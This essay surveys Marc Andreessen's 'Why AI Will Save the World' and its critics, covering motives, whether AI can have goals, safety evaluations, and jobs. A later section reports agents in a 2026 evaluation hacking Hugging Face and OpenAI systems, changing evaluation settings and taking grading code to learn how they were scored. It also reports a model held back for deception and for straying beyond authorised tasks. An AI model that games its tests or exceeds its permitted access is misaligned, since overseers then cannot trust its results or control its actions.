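# Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" and the Replies to It

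## The essay and its case against the motives of AI's critics

*Why AI Will Save the World* is an essay by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published it on 6 June 2023. Andreessen argues that artificial intelligence will improve almost everything people care about, that public fear of it is irrational, and that companies should build it as fast as they can. Bloggers, podcasters, academics and at least one other investor wrote replies.

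As a student at the University of Illinois, Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape. He is now known as an investor and a writer of manifestos. "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011) predicted that software companies would take over one industry after another, and "It's Time to Build" (2020) complained that Western institutions had handled the pandemic badly. The AI essay is nearly 7,000 words long, according to Guzman's same-day report, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (2023).

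The essay came at the end of a spring of public warnings about AI. ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate its own), had been public for six months. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades, answered in *Time* that a pause was too little and that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in May so that he could speak about the dangers. On 30 May he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Writers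 on the subject use the term "existential risk" for the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Also in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate the technology, as Shin (2023) recalled in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

Andreessen explained his reasons to the technology analyst Ben Thompson a few weeks later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. He said the technology industry has a duty to explain what it does. He was also frustrated that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals, and he felt he could not let demands for new laws go on amid it. He compared the mood to the early pandemic, when New York City asked people to drop off rain ponchos for hospital staff to wear.

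Andreessen argues that intelligence improves nearly every outcome in a person's life, from income to health to raising children, and that it built the material world. Because AI multiplies intelligence, he expects it to improve nearly everything further. He then responds to five fears about AI. He calls the fear that AI will kill us a category error, which means attributing to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, because software has no wants. He treats the fear that hateful or false output will ruin society as a pretext for censorship. He calls that censorship "alignment", a word that researchers use for making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. He says the fear for jobs rests on the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work to be shared out. He rejects the fear of inequality because he thinks whoever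 owns a technology earns most by selling it to everybody. He accepts the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and would respond with existing law and with AI used for defence. He wants big companies, startups and "open source" projects to build AI quickly and without hindrance, and the West to move faster than China. By open source he means roughly what others call open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

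The dispute over the first fear, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took up in his reply, involves two more terms. Goal-directed behaviour adjusts to obstacles so as to reach an outcome, whether or not the system feels or wants anything. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Agents have gone from a curiosity to ordinary products since Andreessen wrote his essay.

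### Moral panic

Before addressing fears about AI, Andreessen argues against the people who hold them. He writes that every technology that mattered, including electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, set off a moral panic, a spreading public fear that exaggerates a possible concern. His evidence is the Pessimists Archive, a project that documents old alarms about new inventions. He is more careful here than his tone suggests, and grants that many new technologies have had bad outcomes and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. But he argues that hysteria makes the serious concerns harder to confront.

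The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who posted a copy of the essay with his own notes in the margin, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. To know how much to discount a new alarm, one needs the share of past alarms that proved false, and a collection of only false alarms cannot provide it. True alarms are easy to find. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. A record of past alarms could not help in judging warnings of extinction anyway, since if one had come true, nobody would be left to archive it.

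History gives some reason to be slow to believe the next alarm. But this argument applies to alarms in general, and how far to discount the alarm about AI depends on its content.

### Baptists and bootleggers

"Why AI Will Save the World" then applies a model from economics in which two groups push for the same law, "Baptists" out of sincere conviction and "bootleggers" because they profit from the restriction. The names come from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which devout Christians wanted on moral grounds and which made smugglers rich. In the essay's account, the Baptists of AI are those who believe in existential risk ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers are chief executives who would gain if regulation created a cartel of government-approved vendors, protected from competition by startups and open source.

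Andreessen then adds that the bootleggers win. This is usually called regulatory capture, where rules end up serving the established firms they were meant to restrain. His one detailed example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American banking reform that followed the financial crisis. In his account, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail" and Congress passed a law in the reformers' name, but the big banks co-opted it and are now much larger.

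This is the best part of the case against the critics because it does not depend on their being wrong. Andreessen says the Baptists may be sincere and right and still serve as cover. Someone who believes in existential risk can accept the whole argument and conclude that the drafting of AI laws needs watching. But the example does not support the flat claim that bootleggers win. The largest banks had already grown by buying failing rivals during the crisis, as JPMorgan Chase did with Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008, two years before the Act. The law therefore cannot explain all of their size today, and Andreessen does not estimate what would have happened without it. Prohibition itself was repealed in 1933, against the bootleggers' interests.

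Andreessen also stretches the model. He writes that a cynic would count as bootleggers the people whom universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay to attack AI. Later he says in his own voice that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers are "paid to be doomers". But a bootlegger in the economists' sense profits from the restriction, while a researcher's salary depends on interest in the problem, and a law that solved the problem might well end the job. Jacobs also followed one of the links that Andreessen gives as evidence, which leads to a Stanford report that assesses both the progress and the risks of AI. The university already employed the researchers who wrote it. Jacobs calls Andreessen's description of them "a plain old lie", though a milder verdict is that the link does not support the claim.

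### The cult

Under the first fear, Andreessen offers two further explanations of motive. One is that vanity leads some people who build AI to warn about it. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin, and advises readers to watch what such people do. The advice has some merit, since several signatories of the May statement were running the companies racing to build the systems. But the essay does not consider other explanations for the mismatch between their words and conduct, such as the belief that somebody less careful would otherwise build the systems.

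Andreessen's other explanation is that AI risk has become a millenarian cult, one that believes in a coming transformation of society after which everything will be different. He takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts AI equivalents in square brackets, so that "the disaster or battle to come" becomes the AI apocalypse or its prevention. The definition fits less closely than this makes it appear. He gives no equivalent for the phrase about a devout group who bring about or survive the change. The definition also says believers will be rewarded in a purified world, which he has to reduce to being acknowledged as correct. He also treats the airstrikes that Yudkowsky had written about as typical of the whole position. Jacobs, who finds Yudkowsky "pretty weird", objects that Yudkowsky is hardly a typical critic.

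In the Stratechery interview, Andreessen made the same charge in more measured language. He borrowed the economist Thomas Sowell's distinction between people with an unconstrained vision, who expect sweeping transformation, and people with a constrained one, who proceed a step at a time and distrust their own conclusions. He put the critics in the first group and himself in the second. Thompson, who mostly agreed with him about AI, pointed out that Andreessen seemed quite unconstrained about the benefits. Andreessen answered that they would arrive gradually, by "slouching" towards utopia. That answer is hard to reconcile with his essay. "Why AI Will Save the World" predicts a straight spiral up to a material utopia if machines took over all human labour, so Andreessen is himself a millenarian if the term means someone who expects AI to change everything.

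After the Dodd-Frank passage, Andreessen acknowledges that identifying the actors and impugning their motives is not enough, and that the arguments deserve consideration on their merits. Jacobs says that Andreessen never does this for the question of extinction and "just called names". That is a little unfair. Before returning to motives, Andreessen makes two substantive arguments, that a machine cannot want anything and that the doomers offer no testable hypothesis. Jacobs agrees with the conclusion, since he sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he objects to the way Andreessen reaches it.

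### Andreessen's own interest

If being paid is a reason to discount what someone says about AI, it is also a reason to discount what investors say. Jacobs makes this point most forcefully, arguing that Andreessen gets richer the more AI succeeds and that he never addresses this in the essay. Andreessen does say in its last lines that he and his firm are thrilled to back as many AI engineers as they can. Thompson opened the interview by telling Andreessen that he usually avoids venture capitalists because they tend to promote their own holdings. Andreessen jokingly called this "rank bigotry" and added that he avoids bringing up specific companies because his firm is a regulated investment adviser.

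That interest has since become easier to measure. In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. According to Fortune (2025), the network aims to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it sees as holding the industry back. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported in January that filings showed Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million. All of the next quarter's $25 million came from a16z and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that by 31 March the two men had given $25 million each, about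 two thirds of the $75.5 million that the main committee had raised.

By late August the founders and their firm had given $115.3 million, making them the largest donors of the midterm season. That figure comes from a New York Times analysis, which RecentlyHeard reposted as *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026). It covers all their federal giving, including money meant to shape cryptocurrency regulation, so it overstates what they spent on AI.

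The spending achieved less than its donors hoped. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, put $50.7 million into the primaries, including $21.3 million in the fight over a single New York candidate, Alex Bores. After that they mostly stayed out of sight. Shortly before the November vote, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and observers told Sledge that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The headline of Stan (2026) reads *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI committees together spent $250 million and that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026)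 puts the crypto share at $170 million, so the overall defeat is only weak evidence about how voters see AI.

The donations also allow a rough test of the essay's cartel prediction, that the heads of large AI companies would use the fear of AI to obtain rules that shut out competitors. In 2023 Altman's request for regulation looked like an example. Three years later, the donations support both sides. OpenAI's president, Brockman, and his wife Anna have given $25 million to Leading the Future, which pushes for lighter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, which says that it wants tighter rules than its rival does. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related non-profit, on condition that none of it went to elections. A follower of the model can call Anthropic the bootlegger, since a company worth close to a trillion dollars can afford compliance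 more easily than a startup can. But Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI is worth about the same. OpenAI presumably has as much to gain from a cartel, yet its president has funded the other side. The model also lacks a category for people who profit when a restriction fails to pass, as the largest donors here do.

These interests are a reason to check Andreessen's claims more carefully, as they would be for anyone, but they don't show that he is insincere or mistaken. He made the same sort of argument for technology in 2011, long before the super PAC existed. Nor do all AI investors share his opinions. Within about a week of the essay, Point Nine, another venture capital firm with AI investments, published *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, which accepts all the benefits he lists but disagrees with him beyond that.

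### "The Dial of Progress"

Later that June, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly survey of AI news, offered an account of Andreessen's own motive in "The Dial of Progress." He considered both Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, who had just responded to the extinction statement, highly intelligent and well-meaning, and he wanted to know why both had published arguments he found bizarrely poor. He did not go through Andreessen's essay point by point.

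His theory is that they think public debate cannot handle nuance. On this view, a society in practice has a single dial that sets how freely people may build and try things, in housing and energy as much as in AI. A higher setting brings growth, with accidents and disruption, but if the dial is turned down, everything needs somebody's permission and civilisation eventually stagnates. Ideally, society would turn it up nearly everywhere, with a narrow exception for whatever might kill everyone, but that message is too subtle for politics. Any talk of AI risk pushes the dial down across the board, and the resulting rules protect insiders without preventing the catastrophe. They therefore think it sensible to cheer for progress by whatever means work, and hardly care whether each argument is true.

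Mowshowitz supports this reading of Cowen with an exchange from March 2020. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed letting small groups deliberately infect themselves with Covid, in isolation, to reduce total harm. Cowen treated this as equivalent to the loose Dutch lockdown. When Hanson protested, Cowen replied that everything "gets filtered through public choice" and that only very blunt messages get through.

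He thinks the theory is partly right, since much of the argument over Covid did become a choice between doing more and doing less. But policy on masks, surfaces and the outdoors became saner over time, and he credits the people who kept supporting the sensible version of a measure while opposing the silly one. If he controlled the dial, he would turn it all the way up, even though that would include AI and carry a real risk of disaster, because he thinks a prosperous society with something to look forward to would make better decisions, including about AI. If AI capabilities and everything else had separate dials, he would turn the second all the way up and expect less pressure to turn up the first. He suspects that supporters of progress are losing nearly everywhere else and have fixed on AI as their last hope.

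What he will not accept is the use of arguments as soldiers, good for whatever ground they take. He mentions Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's word for explaining why an opponent came to be wrong without first showing that he is. Each camp, he says, sees the other as the one breaking faith, and he proposes some trades:

- Both sides drop the pose and discuss how far the one-dial theory is true, and which interventions would have which results.
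- People worried about extinction concentrate on private, targeted work with laboratories and officials, where nuance is possible, and get private support in return.
- They ask less for a slowdown and more for equal investment in solutions. Hinton had suggested matching each dollar spent on making AI more capable with a similar sum on keeping it from killing us, a ratio well above what Mowshowitz saw even at Anthropic.
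- They campaign openly for progress in housing, energy, medicine and the like, while the dial's defenders move their own efforts to those fields and decline to argue about extinction in public.

One commenter on the post denied that there is a single dial for anything as broad as progress, and thought the theory gave its adherents a flattering excuse for the crude shouting they blame on the masses. This reader argued that even with Covid, the problem was that elites assumed people could not follow two ideas at once, so they said that masks do not work when they could have said that masks were scarce and nurses needed them first. Another saw the theory as a way to manipulate people by giving them only two options and making one horrible. A third accepted the dial but saw no sense in cheering for superhuman AI, which this reader expected within a decade or two whatever anyone shouted.

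Andreessen's own words give the dial theory mixed support. He writes that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability", which is very close to the theory, although he is writing about restrictions on speech. When Thompson asked whether his firm's enthusiasm for crypto had hurt his credibility on AI, he doubted that political capital works that way, and said that whatever influence the firm has comes from being "a hundred percent" on the side of innovation. Thompson also suggested, much as Mowshowitz does, that Andreessen might have dismissed the risk because Covid had shown that no reasonable middle path was achievable. According to Stratechery, Andreessen instead replied that he was an engineer, that AI is mathematics and code, and that he could find no testable hypothesis in the doomers' books. Someone acting on the dial theory might say exactly that in public, which makes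 the theory hard to refute, but the simpler reading is that he believes what he wrote.

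## Is AI only math and code? The argument that it cannot want to kill us

Andreessen answers the fear of extinction directly in only a few sentences. He writes that AI "is math – code – computers", and that people build, own, use and control it. He argues that billions of years of evolution prepared animals and humans to fight for survival, and that AI has no such history. In his view, AI "doesn't want" and has no goals because it is not alive, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This argument is often shortened to the claim that AI is "just math", which is a reasonable paraphrase because he opens the essay by calling AI "a computer program like any other".

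The argument has four steps:

1. Only living things shaped by evolution have goals.
2. AI is not alive, and evolution did not shape it.
3. So AI has no goals.
4. A thing without goals will not decide to kill anyone, so AI will not kill us.

The claim that people control AI is separate from the claim that it has no goals. People can control a guard dog, which has goals, and lose control of a fire, which has none. Andreessen also challenges those who warn that AI could kill us to name a testable hypothesis, say what would falsify it, and explain how anyone would know that AI was nearing a danger zone.

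In *AI #15*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) explained that he wrote detailed responses to Andreessen and Cowen but deleted them because he decided they missed the point. He shared some other people's reactions instead. The AI researcher Sherjil Ozair called the essay "Cargo Cult Optimism". The entrepreneur Emmett Shear thought Andreessen was wrong on the merits but at least coherent on the surface, unlike people who say both that AI might cause extinction and that everyone should relax.

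### Goals without life

A chess program is as lifeless as a toaster. For each legal move, it works through the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on for several turns, then scores each resulting position. It picks the move that leaves it with the highest score if the opponent makes the best reply. In the simplest case, where it looks ahead only one move *a* and one reply *b*, it chooses the *a* that maximizes the minimum of *v(a, b)* over all replies, where *v* is the score.

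If the opponent blocks a chess program's attack, the program finds another. It will give up its queen when that leads to checkmate, and it protects its king without being afraid. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used chess computers to argue that the practical way to predict such a machine is to treat it as wanting to win, whatever is going on inside it.

"Goal" can therefore mean a felt desire or goal-directed behaviour. Andreessen may well be right that AI has no felt desires, but a chess program beats people without any. If he means goal-directed behaviour, his claim that AI has no goals was already false of chess programs in 2023. He relies on the first meaning to make the claim true and on the second to make AI look harmless.

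The fact that AI did not evolve does not show that it cannot have goals. Natural selection produced goal-directed animals by keeping those whose behaviour had certain results, and training a neural network also works by results, adjusting the network's parameters in whatever direction improves a score. One reader of Dwarkesh Patel's reply, "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", concluded that a language model therefore already has a goal, to minimise its loss function (the measure of its errors), and may develop others. But a model trained to minimise its loss function need not have that as its goal, just as evolution selected humans for having children and humans still invented contraception. This is not very reassuring, because it means that the makers cannot infer a system's goals from the target they trained it on.

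Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, went further in *Time* that spring, arguing that competition among AI systems would act like natural selection and favour selfish behaviour and self-preservation. The economist Robin Hanson answered that evolution had shaped everything on Earth, so he saw no special reason to fear it in AI. A better answer, which also helps Andreessen, is that companies decide which systems to keep and copy, and they mostly want obedient ones, much as dog breeders do. This answer holds as long as companies can tell whether their systems are obedient.

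Attempts to make AI safe can also produce goal-directed behaviour. *AI #15* quotes the researcher Nora Belrose, who pointed out that training a model to refuse harmful requests sets it against some of its users. A user may plan many steps ahead to get around the refusal, so the model has to plan as well to win. A writer known as Janus added that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had shown some of its most agent-like behaviour, such as guessing at hostile intentions and running searches unasked, when serving its rules or opposing them.

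Jacobs objects that Andreessen changes his description of AI to suit the argument. Andreessen says the AI tutor is "infinitely compassionate" and gives a child "the machine version of infinite love" when he is listing benefits, but describes AI as code that feels nothing when he discusses danger. Jacobs mentions a chatbot that tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife, and predicts that Andreessen would say it was only processing language. Andreessen could reply that "compassionate" describes how the output comes across, and he does link to a report that a chatbot answered patients' questions more empathetically than doctors did. But then "hostile" can also describe output, even if the AI feels nothing.

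### Harm without a wish to harm

Even if AI has no goals, it also doesn't follow that AI will not kill us. Patel gives the example of Chernobyl, which melted down although the scientists who built it did not want that and the reactor had no goals. He adds that the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not want to release a pandemic, but this is a weaker example because nobody has established that they released one. One of his readers objected that operator error caused the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor's design was also at fault, but if the reader were right, the example would be even stronger evidence against Andreessen, because human control would have failed.

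Andreessen's essay contains another example, fire, which can do great harm although it is not alive and has no goals. Before arguing that AI cannot want to kill us, he traces the fear of AI to old stories, from Prometheus to *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films, and says that they serve to make people take the risks of new technology seriously. He grants there that fire can burn down entire cities.

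Andreessen is denying something narrower, that AI will "decide" to kill humanity, and he has a point against the killer robots of films. But people who worry about extinction usually argue that a capable system could be dangerous without hating anyone. Almost any goal, they say, is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off, so the system might seek all of these whatever its makers built it to do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch the coffee, which it can't do if somebody has switched it off. The Chernobyl comparison shows that something can do harm without wanting to, but it doesn't illustrate this argument, because a reactor does not work around the people trying to shut it down. A radiation leak, however terrible, is also very far from extinction, so the claim that AI could do harm on that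 scale needs a separate argument.

What a thing is made of does not limit what it can do, either. Human brains are chemistry, and nobody infers from this that people are harmless. In 2012 an error in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost the firm about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. People had built this code, owned it and used it. They could also have switched it off, but they needed those 45 minutes to understand what was happening.

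The remaining argument is that people control AI, which Andreessen lists among the basic facts about it, along with its being code. This was more or less true of software in 2023. The question is whether it will stay true of much more capable systems, and he offers no argument that it will. Patel wrote that the dispute concerns something "potentially more powerful than any human". Some of Patel's readers objected that Andreessen promises only to augment human intelligence, but Andreessen also expects AI to help cure all diseases and take us to the stars. He predicts that generals will have AI advisers, and he calls AI the likely "control layer for everything in the world". If that is right, losing control of it would be far more serious than a brief fall in the stock market.

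Another of Patel's readers thought "control" was the wrong word for the problem. A government may have full control of its nuclear weapons and still be unable to stop others from using theirs or to escape the incentives the weapons create. People could likewise lose the ability to direct events even if AI does exactly what its owners tell it to do.

### Runaway AI and the orthogonality thesis

Andreessen took up some of these criticisms in Aarthi and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, a podcast episode with friendly hosts, one of whom was then a partner at his firm. They asked him about AI as a runaway process and about the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In his example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might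 fully understand that people object to being turned into paperclips and do it anyway.

In a remark the hosts quote, Andreessen distinguishes sophisticated capabilities from sophisticated intentions. This is a better argument than his toaster comparison. A system can grow much more capable without acquiring any plan of its own, and anyone who assumes that capability must bring a plan with it needs to show why. But Bostrom also separates capability from intentions, and he draws the opposite lesson, that greater capability does not bring good intentions either.

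Andreessen also said that "you can morally reason with an LLM today" (an LLM is a large language model). Language models do grasp what people mean quite well, which is evidence against one version of the paperclip story, in which the machine is too literal-minded to understand what its makers meant. The orthogonality thesis, however, concerns what a system acts on, and a system could understand ethics without acting on it, as a swindler can. The remark also fits badly with the essay's comparison of AI to a toaster, which cannot reason morally.

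On 28 June 2023, three weeks after the essay, Andreessen debated the neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris. *Debating the Future of AI* (Harris, 2023) lists the significance of evolution and the alignment problem among their topics. In a 2016 talk, Harris had argued that people do not hate ants, and even take care not to step on them, but destroy them without a thought when an anthill is in the way of a building. By this analogy, an AI could kill people without malice if it had a goal and they were in the way. The disagreement therefore comes back to whether a machine can pursue a goal without being alive, and the chess program shows that it can.

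A reader who thought Patel had misunderstood the category error defended Andreessen better than the essay does. This reader wrote that AI is a buzzword for programs that run statistical models, and that imagining one that escapes control does not show that anybody can build it. The reader compared regulating AI on that basis to regulating lasers in case someone built one that cut through the Earth's core. Nuclear bombs and viruses were different, the reader argued, because anyone can demonstrate what they do. When another reader pointed out that many leading experts took the risk seriously, the first called this an appeal to authority.

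Most people would accept that law should rest on evidence, but this does not always require waiting for an accident. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions for experiments that spliced genes from different organisms, before any such experiment had hurt anyone. Many of their fears proved exaggerated and officials later relaxed the rules, so both sides can cite the case. Andreessen worries about the downside of such caution, and told Aarthi and Sriram that the fear of nuclear weapons had kept nuclear power "on a shelf for 50 years". The reader's defence concerns what programs can actually do, so new programs can weaken it.

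### What would count as evidence

Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis was reasonable, and in June 2023 many of the people he was addressing could not meet it. The cryptographer Paul Crowley asked people what they would have to see in a blog post or video to think that AI now had agency, and Mowshowitz found almost all the answers poor. But before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, a small outside team had already tested whether the model could copy itself and gather money and computing power on its own, and found that it could not. That team later became METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

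Nobody can test the risk of extinction by experiment. Andreessen's claim can't be tested that way either, because only the catastrophe could refute it. Daniel Rubio and Amanda Askell, two philosophers quoted in *AI #15*, argued that the burden of proof falls on whoever is trying to change somebody's mind. By that standard, critics who want new laws need to give the public evidence, and so does an essayist who wants to persuade people that there is no danger.

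Engineers estimate the chance of a nuclear meltdown before one happens by testing the valves, pumps and operators. Researchers can also test parts of the case for existential risk, such as whether AI systems reach outcomes in ways nobody intended and whether they get around the limits that people set.

Events in July 2026 bore on both. While OpenAI was evaluating agents' cybersecurity skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents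 built on the work of others on 19 July to run commands on the company's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California has since sued the company over it.

This is goal-directed behaviour on a large scale, in systems no more alive than a chess program. As Andreessen says, people built, owned and used the agents, but for a time they did not control them. He could answer that people had told the agents to hack, because this was a hacking test, and that a badly sealed test is an ordinary engineering failure. Both points are fair, but engineering failures can be disastrous, as Chernobyl was, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

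The incident gives much less support to fears of extinction. The agents apparently wanted to do well in a test, in the thin sense that a chess program wants to win. METR's account does not suggest that they were trying to hurt anyone or to take power for its own sake. The incident does make one step in the doomers' argument more believable, that a system with a modest goal may seize things it was not given because they help it reach that goal. But disempowering humanity would require abilities and opportunities far beyond what these agents showed in breaking into a company's computers.

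Two months later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Toasters, to which Andreessen compares AI, don't need to be tested for either problem. But people ran the tests and held the model back because of the results, which is the control that Andreessen takes for granted. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

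### How anyone would know

Andreessen's question "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?" has a better answer now than it had in 2023. The leading laboratories have adopted safety frameworks in which they name dangerous abilities in advance and commit to stronger safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic, for instance, has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

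Outsiders can check some of these ratings. OpenAI rates the ability of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out cyberattacks as "Critical". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own trial and reported it in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy...* (December 2026). With their safeguards off and some extra access from a setup error, both models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. Since models can pass or fail this test, the claim that a model can carry out such an attack is a testable hypothesis, although it concerns hacking.

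The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is the closest to the fear of losing control, because systems that help build their successors could improve faster than people can check them. Anthropic's threshold applies if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published five days earlier, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

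This only partly meets Andreessen's request, because an expectation is harder to falsify than a measurement. Outsiders also cannot properly check this expectation, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The companies choose their own thresholds and usually judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them. Crossing a threshold can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not how likely that ability is to lead to catastrophe, so the doomers' largest claim remains untested.

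Andreessen's demand assumes that a system will not interfere with its own test. He did not foresee the problem raised by the July incident, in which agents broke into another company's systems, apparently to find out how their evaluation was scored. If models can learn what examiners are looking for, a good result is weaker evidence that they are safe.

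## Jobs, wages and inequality: the economic argument

Most economists would recognise Andreessen's argument about jobs, and even Jacobs is pleased that he finally addresses the question. Andreessen writes that people have feared for their jobs since the mechanical loom, most recently in an "outsourcing panic" in the 2000s and an "automation panic" in the 2010s. Yet by late 2019, he says, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. He traces the fear to the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed, so every task a machine takes over leaves less for people.

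History supports Andreessen's argument somewhat less than he suggests. In Britain, output per worker grew much faster than wages during the first decades of the factory system, and handloom weavers lost most of their income. The NonZero Newsletter objects that the outsourcing fear was about jobs leaving high-wage countries such as the United States. A job that moves from Ohio to Bangalore doesn't change the number of jobs worldwide, so that number can't show whether the fear was right. Still, none of these episodes ended in permanent mass unemployment, which is what Andreessen mainly denies.

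### From lower prices to new jobs

In Andreessen's account, machines let each worker produce more, so goods cost less to make and prices fall. Buyers spend the money they save on other things. Companies grow or start up to meet the new demand, and they hire the people the machines replaced.

Suppose that 100 workers make a product, that labour is the only cost, and that a new machine doubles what each worker can make. The price halves. The effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If *e* is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^*e*. Each unit now needs half as much labour, so employment becomes 100 × 2^*e* ÷ 2, or 100 × 2^(*e*−1).

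| Elasticity *e* | Units sold (100 before) | Workers (100 before) | Spending on the product (100 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, 29 people lose their jobs. But buyers also spend 29 percent less on the product, and if they spend the savings on things that take as much labour per dollar, other trades will need 29 more workers. With an elasticity of 2, the trade doubles its workforce, but other trades may shrink if buyers spend less on them to buy more of this product. Nobody can tell from one trade alone whether a machine has destroyed jobs overall.

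In May 2026 David George (2026), a general partner at Andreessen's firm, restated the argument at greater length in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, with examples that fit the formula. Farming employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2 percent in 2017, although farm output almost tripled. Employment presumably fell because people can eat only so much. By contrast, as cars became cheaper, both production and employment rose sharply. Payrolls at travel agencies are about half what they were in 2000, yet the age-adjusted share of Americans in work is about the same.

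In a footnote, George grants that demand for some things has a limit, since a third car is "probably overkill" for a household, but he finds it absurd to suppose that demand for thinking is near its limit. He is probably right, but it doesn't follow that people will do the thinking. Andreessen recommends Frédéric Bastiat's satire in which candlemakers ask the government to block out the sun because it competes with them unfairly. The satire works because free light makes a country richer. But although the world uses far more light now than in Bastiat's time, candlemakers supply almost none of it.

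Jacobs also corrects the statement that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". He notes that hardly anyone tends a loom today, so Andreessen must mean that technology doesn't destroy jobs without making others possible. Jacobs suspects that Andreessen avoids this wording because it raises the question of whether the new jobs are as satisfying as the old. He adds that Andreessen used to be aware of "bullshit jobs", the anthropologist David Graeber's name for work that even the people doing it consider pointless. Andreessen's reasoning from prices to jobs doesn't resolve whether the new jobs will be as satisfying. It gives no reason to expect worse jobs either, and plenty of the farm and mill work that machines replaced was miserable.

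### From productivity to wages

Andreessen says wages will rise because the market pays workers according to their marginal productivity, the value an employer gains by adding one more worker with everything else unchanged. If a worker adds $30 an hour and earns $20, a rival firm can offer $25 and still profit, so competition pushes the wage towards $30. Technology makes workers more productive, so either their current employer will pay them more or another one will.

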